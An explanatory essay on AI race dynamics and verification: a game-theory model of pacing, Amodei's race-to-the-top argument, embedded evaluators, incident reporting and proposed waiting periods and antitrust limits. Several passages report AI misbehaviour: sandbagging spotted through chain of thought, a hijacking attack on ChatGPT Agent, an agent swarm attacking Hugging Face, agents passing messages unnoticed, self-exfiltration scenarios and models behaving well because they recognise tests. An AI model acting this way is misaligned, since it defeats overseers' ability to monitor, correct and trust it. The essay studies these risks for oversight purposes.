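Real companies watch each other and adjust their safety levels as they go, rather than setting them once. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* with two firms that can change speed at any moment.

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. A safety threshold, representing the capability that researchers and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. While either firm is above it, both face a hazard rate, which is the chance of a disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. A disaster ends both firms' profits forever. If a firm above the threshold pauses, the danger remains until the threshold catches up.

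Before any disaster, a firm with capability A and a rival with capability B earns profits at the rate

e^(αA − βB)

where α (alpha) measures how much the firm gains from its own progress and β (beta) how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

Suppose α = 0.10, β = 0.06, g = 0.5 and the discount rate is 12 percent a year, so the firms value next year's profits about 12 percent less than this year's. Both firms start level at the safety threshold. If both pace (advance at the same speed as safety), their profits grow by 0.5 × (0.10 − 0.06) = 2 percent a year. Each firm is then worth 1/(0.12 − 0.02) = 10 times its current annual profit.

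If both firms race, their profits grow by 4 percent a year, but a disaster may end them. Assuming the hazard is constant above the threshold, each firm is worth 1/(0.12 − 0.04 + hazard), or 1/(0.08 + hazard).

| Hazard per year | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 11.1 | 10 | Only racing |
| 2% | 10 | 10 | Both possible |
| 3% | 9.1 | 10 | Both possible |
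| 5% | 7.7 | 10 | Both possible |
| 6% | 7.1 | 10 | Only pacing |

In an equilibrium, neither firm can do better by changing its plan while the other keeps its own. Fudenberg and Koh focus on plans that depend only on the two capabilities and the safety threshold, and they find two cutoffs.

The lower cutoff is (1 − g)(α − β), which is 2 percent here. Racing adds 2 percentage points to each firm's yearly growth, so both firms prefer to race when the hazard is below the cutoff. Pacing can't last then, even if each firm threatens to punish the other for speeding up.

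The upper cutoff is a hazard of (1 − g)α, or 5 percent a year. Above it, a firm that is ahead does better by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold and slows to the speed of safety for two years. It gives up one unit of capability, which lowers its later profits by about 10 percent, and avoids two years of danger. At a hazard of 5 percent a year, the loss and the gain are about equal.

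Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but they may still race. Suppose the hazard is 3 percent and Acorn slows down while Birch keeps racing. The danger is as great as before because Birch still advances the frontier at full speed. Acorn also falls behind, and its profits shrink by 1 percent a year. This leaves Acorn worth 6.25, compared with 9.1 if it raced too. Acorn should therefore slow down only if it expects Birch to do the same.

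One way to create that expectation is a "grim trigger", in which both firms pace until one breaks away and then both race forever. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that races. A firm that breaks away would get a value of 9.1 instead of 10.

The firms also have to start slowing down early enough. In the example, two evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety can catch up within about 2.1 years at a hazard of 3 percent, or 4.8 years at 5 percent. If it would take longer, they prefer to keep racing, because the danger continues during a pause while their growth stops. A company that says it will slow down once the danger is clearer may find that doing so is no longer in its interest by then.

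Faster safety research helps rivals cooperate. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.8 and 2 percent, and at a hazard of 3 percent only pacing remains an equilibrium. Faster safety research lets firms that pace grow almost as fast as firms that race. It also makes racing less dangerous, but in the model that effect is weaker.

### Hidden capabilities

A company can use a model internally for months before its rivals see it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a delay between developing a capability and deploying it. During the delay, a company can speed up in secret and build a lead that its rival can't erase.

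At a hazard of 2.2 percent, the firms in the example can keep pacing if the delay is no longer than about eight months. At 3 percent the limit is about 3.9 years, and at 5 percent or more they can keep pacing however long the delay is.

The limits also shrink when competition is fiercer. Suppose α is 0.50 and β is 0.46, so each firm gains and loses much more from progress. The values of joint racing and joint pacing don't change, because they depend only on the difference between α and β. But at a hazard of 3 percent, the longest tolerable delay falls from 3.9 years to about five months. The upper cutoff also rises from 5 to 25 percent, so racing remains an equilibrium at much higher hazards. AI is probably closer to this case because a company that holds back can quickly lose customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, as 80,000 Hours points out.

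Fudenberg and Koh conclude that openness about internal capabilities makes pacing easier. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues because developers use information differently in the two models. Armstrong's teams choose their safety level once, so knowing a rival's skill only helps them decide whether a gamble is worth taking. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, so a firm that expects its rival to notice cheating has less reason to cheat. The second model is closer to how companies behave, unless progress becomes too fast for anyone to respond.

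### How much depends on the assumptions

The model has two firms, which some observers think roughly matches the industry. In the newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto argues that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the frontier and that others will struggle to catch up. But a third company willing to race could undo an agreement between the two, because the danger depends on the most advanced firm.

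*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. It also warns of the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many people who can each act alone decides for everyone. Suppose each developer has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 10 percent with two developers and 40 percent with ten. The number of developers able to build a frontier system is much smaller than 72, but it could grow as the technology becomes cheaper.

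The firms in the model also know the hazard and the threshold, while real developers disagree about both. If one company thinks racing carries a hazard of 1 percent a year and the other thinks 4 percent, the first will want to race even if the second promises to pace. A company would also have trouble telling where it stood. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the AI writer Nathan Lambert argues that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause.

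In the model, safety progresses at a fixed rate, g, but in practice companies can affect that rate. If they spend the time gained by pacing on safety research, g rises and cooperation becomes easier. If safety researchers need the newest AI models for their experiments, slowing capabilities could slow safety as well. AI that does AI research could speed up capabilities more than safety. If it doubled the maximum speed of development without helping safety work, the cutoffs in the example would triple to 6 and 15 percent. Companies would then keep pacing only if the danger were much greater, though AI that advanced so quickly might well be more dangerous.

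Finally, the firms care only about their own profits. Hubinger's minimum estimate, a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, is equivalent to a constant hazard of about 1.05 percent a year. If a firm in the example assumed that racing carried this risk, it would still race, because it would count human extinction only as a loss of its own future profits.

Even modest concern for others can make a firm prefer pacing to racing. A firm would prefer pacing even at a hazard of 1 percent if it counted the harm to everyone else as a loss of 15, which is one and a half times its own value under pacing. Fudenberg and Koh agree that firms would find it easier to pace if they took social losses into account. Askell and colleagues treat firms that care only about profit as a worst case, and think that other motives rarely push against responsible development.

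They may be too optimistic about that. Developers who want to protect the world may race because they trust themselves more than their rivals. If several companies each believe they are the safest, their good intentions can increase the enmity between them.

### The race to the top

Amodei thinks competition can also make companies more careful. He says Anthropic tries to start a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice works and market pressure leads others to copy it. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

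His main example is recruitment. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

If he is right, being careful has a benefit of its own that the tables above leave out. If we add 1 to Acorn's payoff for being careful in the coordination problem, Acorn gets 7 instead of 6 when Birch is careful and 2 instead of 1 when Birch races. Racing would still give it 5 and 1.8 in those two cases, so Acorn should now be careful whatever Birch does.

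A recent event fits this account. *From AI race to AI brakes* (Sharma, 2026) reports that after Amodei proposed giving independent evaluators employee-like access to AI companies, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. But this happened two months after the attack on Hugging Face, when OpenAI had other reasons to accept more scrutiny.

Copying can also be slow. *Don't rely on a race to the top* points out that Meta published a safety framework 17 months after Anthropic did, and argues that companies also need a mandatory minimum standard. Anthropic does not seem to have claimed that setting an example is enough, and Amodei wants legislation.

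A more serious objection, which Mowshowitz makes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is that Anthropic competes to build the most capable AI partly to influence others, and this draws them into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top. He thinks running both races is a bad deal because even the best current safety practices are far from adequate. He also doubts the recruitment story, since people who want a job at Anthropic may praise its practices to fit in, which could give other companies a false impression of what recruits want.

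Amodei admits part of this. He says that a leading company has more influence but also speeds up the whole field, and that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't ahead, though less powerfully. He believes Anthropic's record justifies its strategy, and says the company has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. This is the company's own account, and we can't tell from it how fast rivals would have moved without Anthropic.

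Fudenberg and Koh's model supports Mowshowitz on this point, because in it a careful leader that moves above the safety threshold exposes everyone to the same danger as a careless one. Anthropic's influence would have to reduce the hazard or speed up safety work enough to offset the capabilities Anthropic adds.

The race to the top also works best for practices that recruits and customers can see and that cost little to adopt. Publishing safety tests, for example, may attract good researchers. Slowing down is expensive, because a company that releases its models six months late will probably lose customers, who may notice only that a better model is available elsewhere.

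## How can outsiders check what developers are doing?

A company that slows down because a rival has promised to do the same needs a way to check whether the rival is keeping its word. In the prisoner's dilemma between Acorn and Birch, each company gained 1 by racing, whatever the other did. Suppose they agree to be careful and set a penalty of 4 for cheating. If inspectors catch a cheat half the time, the expected penalty is 2, which is more than the gain from racing, so Acorn should keep the agreement. If they catch a cheat one time in five, the expected penalty is only 0.8, and Acorn should race. A larger penalty can make up for weak inspection, but only if inspectors have some chance of catching a cheat.

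Governments need checks for a similar reason. If a company tells an official that its new model can't help terrorists make a virus, the official can't know whether this is true until someone outside the company has tested the model.

Developers and governments each have something the other lacks. Developers have the models, the computing power to run large tests and the staff who trained the systems. Governments have classified knowledge of threats, such as the step at which amateurs trying to make a pathogen usually fail. They can also force a company to hand over documents and make rules that bind every firm, including those that would never volunteer. Nonprofits such as METR know how to test models but have no legal powers, so they see only what a company lets them see.

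### What companies publish

Outsiders can most easily check a company's risk report, which sets out why the company thinks its models are safe enough. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, but the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

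METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests had shown that the model couldn't do such research. The company had not given this reason in its report, so someone who read only the report could not have known that the conclusion was right.

Outsiders can also dispute a company's judgment about whether its models have crossed its own thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the next report, from August. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR could judge this only because Anthropic had shared a private version of the report and a lot of other data.

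In his response to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz says that risk reports often reveal things that embarrass the company. But he doubts that a law could make the required reports hard for a reluctant company to game. He points out that Anthropic has already written one safety framework to satisfy a California law and kept another as its real policy.

Other researchers score companies on what they disclose. In 2023 more than a dozen companies made promises to the White House about safety testing and openness, as the Sun Journal reported. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on public evidence that they had kept these promises. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files a thief would need to run the model, the average was 17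 percent. In the December 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the best overall grade was a C+, and no company got more than a D for its plans to prevent existential harm.

Scores like these depend on what a company discloses as well as how it behaves. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't say so gets a zero, and one that publishes an impressive policy gets credit even if its staff don't follow it.

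### Tests before release

Outsiders can gather evidence that doesn't come from the developer by testing a model directly. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes giving several groups early versions of GPT-5. Specialists in cyberattacks and biology tested models with and without safeguards, since a model that refuses to answer a question may still be able to answer it. Some testers could also read the model's chain of thought, which helped them spot "sandbagging", or deliberately doing badly on a test.

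The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are the best-known government testers. In 2025 CAISI's staff tried to take over ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and programs on a customer's behalf. According to OpenAI, CAISI's staff found two new weaknesses and combined them with a trick for hijacking AI agents. The attack worked about half the time and would have let an intruder control the customer's session and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI says it fixed the weaknesses within one business day.

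That is a good result, but it concerned a kind of flaw that programmers know how to fix. They would have no patch to install if a test suggested that a model was hiding its aims.

Tests before release also come too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. A model that only the company's own staff are using might already start a rogue deployment or tamper with the training of its successor. Other risks depend on the company's habits, such as whether its monitors cover every system and how staff respond to alarms, which testers cannot learn from the finished model alone. The model may also behave well because it recognises the test.

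Rival developers can run tests too. They have the computing power and expertise, and a commercial reason to look for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models and published the results in August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests, although o3 did well. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's models answered more but made more mistakes.

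A rival's tests can reveal a weakness a company never thought to look for. But neither company saw how the other trained its models or what it was running internally, which is what a rival would most need to know before agreeing to slow down.

### Incident reporting

A test can find only the failures that somebody thought to test for. Incident reports cover unexpected failures, but they depend on a company noticing them and telling someone.

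According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the public learned of the July attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which also reported it to law enforcement. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state's attorney general called the attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". No court has tested that number yet.

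California's SB 53 already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But under the law's definition, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. The attack on Hugging Face didn't kill or injure anyone, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if it fell under a separate category for models that deceive their developers to get around controls. This narrow definition leaves out many near misses, which are the failures people can learn from with the least harm.

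Even under a broader definition, developers could not report incidents they had not recognised. In May and June, OpenAI's staff saw agents passing messages but did not grasp what it meant. To catch such a failure early, outsiders have to be present when the first odd results come in.

### Evaluators inside the company

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. They would have the same kind of ongoing access as an employee, and they would check whether the company follows its safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He immediately committed Anthropic to it, and Altman then promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access."

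Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought, for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* relays a TechCrunch report that the researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk assessors use. Anthropic has three tiers of evaluator. Those in the lowest tier need Anthropic's permission to publish, while those in the middle tier see more and can publish without permission. METR is so far the only evaluator in the top tier.

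OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four organisations. The table compares the terms.

| Evaluator | Task | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic can ask for cuts in narrow categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their training or controls | OpenAI approves which staff they can speak to freely |
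| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Spend six weeks, from early December, reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests | Transluce can't publish results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study what happens inside models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

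OpenAI's terms fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

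These limits matter because the most useful evidence may come from someone the company did not think to put on the list. An evaluator who could read staff messages might have connected what one OpenAI team noticed in late May with the July alerts.

Apollo also can't publish anything based on a conversation with approved staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, according to the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a week. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo can't access the logs, Apollo can tell the public only that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how that limits Apollo's conclusions.

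OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027. But Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators until the company fired him, thinks OpenAI is quietly retreating from an "awkward overpromise". Two other safety employees whom OpenAI fired share his worry about the programme.

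Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI deserves credit for choosing credible evaluators when nobody was forcing it to act, though it has not kept Altman's promise. He also thinks Anthropic is giving less than the full access it promised, because even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed outside investigation so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It was separate from the embedded programme and began before it. From August to October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff reviewed internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

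METR tested whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by comparing how fast the company's scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose before and after October 2025. The scores rose 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Inside access raised this estimate. METR's figure was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model because it included models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had hardly changed, and that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. If specialists can misjudge a company's speed this badly from outside, so could a rival deciding whether to keep an agreement.

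The estimate is still rough. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 with models from other companies included. The benchmarks also consist mostly of tasks with clear answers. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said the latest model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. A programmer who finishes one task in a twelfth of the time may still have to wait for an experiment to run.

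Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and used it on a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check but said that the removed details would show other developers how to go faster.

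His reason is plausible, although the secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead. METR could at least publish its conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The public has to trust METR about everything else, so it matters a great deal how independent METR and the other evaluators are.

### How independent are the evaluators?

METR says it accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Transluce isn't taking money for its pilot either. Anthropic, however, pays Accenture, the consulting firm it named as its first embedded evaluator, even though it says evaluators should not hold shares in a company they assess or depend on it financially. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has published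 an open letter against such ties. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it has little reason to embarrass a business partner.

OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the offer down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks much like a contract to help OpenAI, which may be valuable but not an independent check.

People also move between organisations within a small field. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. METR grew out of the research organisation of Paul Christiano, who had also worked at OpenAI and later joined the US government's AI safety institute. Hot Air, a conservative American site, argues that outside auditors are so close to Anthropic, socially and financially, that mandatory audits would put the company's friends in charge of its rivals. Much of its evidence is gossip about private lives,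 but the concern about shared backgrounds is reasonable, because evaluators who learned the subject in the same places may overlook the same things.

METR's conduct counts against the charge that it protects Anthropic. It found the company's February argument inadequate and thought Anthropic's models might have crossed a threshold that the company said they had not. A rule against moving straight from a company to the team that assesses it would help, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts among its protocols. A strict ban would make qualified assessors harder to find, since few people outside the leading companies know how to investigate one.

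Control over what testers publish can matter as much as money. In 2025 OpenAI's testers signed non-disclosure agreements, and the company reviewed and approved what they published. Apollo's new terms are better, because OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding merely because it is unfavourable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers often allow this so that criminals can't exploit a flaw before it is fixed. The delay makes less sense for findings about how a company is run, because outsiders can't exploit them.

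Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against Anthropic. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects six researchers with an employee's access to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. AI can do some of the reading, but the Hugging Face investigators found it unreliable.

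Bank supervisors also have the legal authority to examine a bank without an invitation and order it to change what it is doing. Embedded evaluators can so far only publish and advise, and the White House Accord, in which six technology companies promised to accept outside auditors, is not legally binding. Even legal powers help only if someone uses them in time. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it.

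### After a check finds something

If an evaluator discovers that a model has escaped from a company's systems, they need someone to report it to, and whoever receives the report needs to know what to do. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers have planned badly for this. Their safety policies cover when a company will add safeguards or hold back a model, but rarely cover how it would work with rivals, cloud providers and governments if prevention fails.

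One of Mengesha's examples is a model that copies itself out of a company but can't improve itself. The copy might run on rented computers in several countries. Somebody would have to ask the cloud providers to search for it, and decide whether they could shut down a customer's machines on suspicion alone. At present, the people involved would probably first discuss these questions during the emergency. Mengesha finds one case in which Anthropic's policy responds to other companies' behaviour, but it allows Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without them.

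Other dangerous fields are better prepared for emergencies than AI is. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a standard scale for nuclear accidents, so officials in different countries don't have to argue during an accident about how to describe it. International health rules give governments a deadline for reporting a worrying outbreak.

Mengesha proposes a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and companies, cloud providers and government agencies would each file a plan that sets out what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and revise the scenarios after drills and real incidents. To discourage empty promises, a company could put up a bond that it would lose if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

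Companies have reasons to resist precise plans, which would limit their freedom later and make them pay for standby staff and equipment while everyone else shared the benefit. AI incidents are also harder to sort into types than reactor accidents. Mengesha accepts these difficulties but thinks even plans with no legal force would help, because each party would know what to expect from the others. In climate experiments where players had to contribute jointly to avoid a disaster, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed, when they didn't know where the danger point was.

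A registry could have helped Hugging Face find out whose system had attacked it. With an agreed contact at every developer, Hugging Face could have asked all the developers at once to check their own agents. A registry would have done little about the early alerts that OpenAI's staff misread.

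## How could developers and governments slow down when safety lags?

An evaluator who finds a dangerous model can warn people, but only a company or government can stop the work. During 2026, people at the leading AI companies proposed slowing down voluntarily, by agreement, and by law. The companies held some work back, usually for a few weeks and on terms they set themselves. Hardly any government can yet force them to hold work back.

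### From a letter to an outline for a law

In July 2026, senior employees of several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. They acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted in Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. They wanted outside help because persuading one company to slow down does not slow its rivals.

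Two months later, Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic could take only the first step on its own.

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own. Studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models go wrong in ways researchers can learn from, and he believes an extra year or two of that work would greatly reduce the danger. But researchers may learn even more from next year's models, so one could always use this argument to put off a slowdown. Amodei's case for slowing down now therefore also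 depends on his second claim, that the danger is close. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the swarm that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The earlier of those dates is March 2027, so it is too soon to know whether he was right.

On 30 November he added an outline for legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises. It would apply only to frontier companies and has five parts:

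- Companies would assess a new model's alignment, monitoring and security when they start training it or using it internally, as well as when they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators.
- A much more capable model could not help build its successors for the first 60 to 90 days.
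- Regulators would block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The November outline goes further than the law Amodei proposed in June, which he modelled on aviation safety. The June proposal would have let the government block or reverse a model's release. The outline also covers training and internal use, which matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

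The fifth part requires someone to choose the thresholds. Amodei suggests no values and would leave the choice to a qualified agency. He welcomes an OpenAI proposal to compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. This could give companies a common scale. But a model can become much more dangerous without predicting text any better, for example when its developer gives it new tools or trains it to work alone for days.

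OpenAI has also called for developers to make a safety case before large training runs. The company would have to show that a run is safe enough, so the regulator wouldn't need to know in advance which capabilities are dangerous, as it does when setting a threshold. But this would restrain the company only if someone outside it could reject the safety case.

On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which asks every frontier company to promise never to build superintelligence if that would mean losing control of it. According to Diario TI, their proposal relies on standards agreed between companies and gives government no specific role. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post by a software engineer, points out that the proposal names no threshold, timetable or enforcement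 body.

### What a waiting period would slow

The waiting period is the most concrete of these proposals and is meant to limit recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Mathur reports that Amodei believes AI cannot yet build its successors on its own but may soon be able to.

Suppose the next model would take 180 days to develop with the old model's help, and the new model makes research twice as fast. If researchers use the new model immediately, the work takes 90 days. If they wait 60 days before using it, they do 60 days' worth of work with the old model, then finish the remaining 120 days' worth in 60 days with the new one. The work takes 120 days in total, so the 60-day wait delays the next model by only 30 days.

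In general, if the wait lasts w days and the new model makes research s times as fast as the old one did,

delay = w × (1 − 1/s)

as long as the next model isn't finished before the wait ends.

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 times | 1 day | 5 days | 8 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

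The rule therefore slows progress most when AI contributes most to research, which is sensible for a speed limit on self-improvement. It also gives researchers a fixed period to examine each model before it helps develop its successors.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this wait as an experiment. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, but Anthropic released several models during that year, so a single new model probably adds much less than a doubling. On that estimate, the wait sets Anthropic back by less than a week per model. Amodei admits that it is far shorter than the wait he wants the law to require, and says the company may lengthen it.

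A waiting period would not stop companies from buying more chips, selling the new model or continuing research with the old one. It also would not stop a very fast cycle of models building their successors. If last year's model can build a successor in 40 days, another generation will arrive before a 60-day wait on the newest model is over. Amodei's outline would let an agency extend the wait, and it would probably have to as models improved. A developer might also avoid the rule by training many slightly better models, none of which counts as "much more capable" than the last.

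Anthropic's rule exempts safety work once the company has cleared a model for internal use, and Amodei would exempt it in law too. Without this exemption, a waiting period would slow safety research. But some work is hard to classify. If a developer uses a new model to find a way to stop agents from cheating on programming tests, it gets an agent that is safer and probably better at programming. Amodei says an evaluator could judge such cases. Tech Trenches objects that he doesn't say anyone will check the 14-day wait, record which jobs used the new model or publish the record.

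### Why companies can't simply agree

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal "per se", without further inquiry into their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

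*AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide from the American law firm Holland & Knight, explains that the choice between these tests could decide a case about slowing AI. If two developers jointly pay for safety research and each set their own timetable, they have a good argument for the rule of reason. If they only promise each other to develop more slowly, a court could treat the promise as a plain limit on output, as if two bakeries had agreed to bake less bread.

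Developers who agree to slow down for safety reasons may still break antitrust law. In a 1978 case, a professional society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of short opinions from antitrust experts, one contributor cites this case to argue that officials may not be allowed to weigh safety against lost competition at all.

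On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim that the companies made an illegal agreement on 12 September, when the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google publicly endorsed Amodei's essay. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the law doesn't let competitors "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own.

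The plaintiffs will have to show that a few approving posts amount to an agreement, and that it harmed them. The harm may also be hard to prove. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a separate case in which a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google had held back innovation in search, because they had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. AI subscribers would similarly need evidence that they would have had better chatbots without the agreement. But defending against even a weak lawsuit takes years and money, so it may discourage companies from signing anything more definite.

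### Exemptions and guidance

Amodei asked the government to mediate between the companies or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". In October, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. Such an exemption would go much further than the waiver, because companies can discuss safety without agreeing to delay anything.

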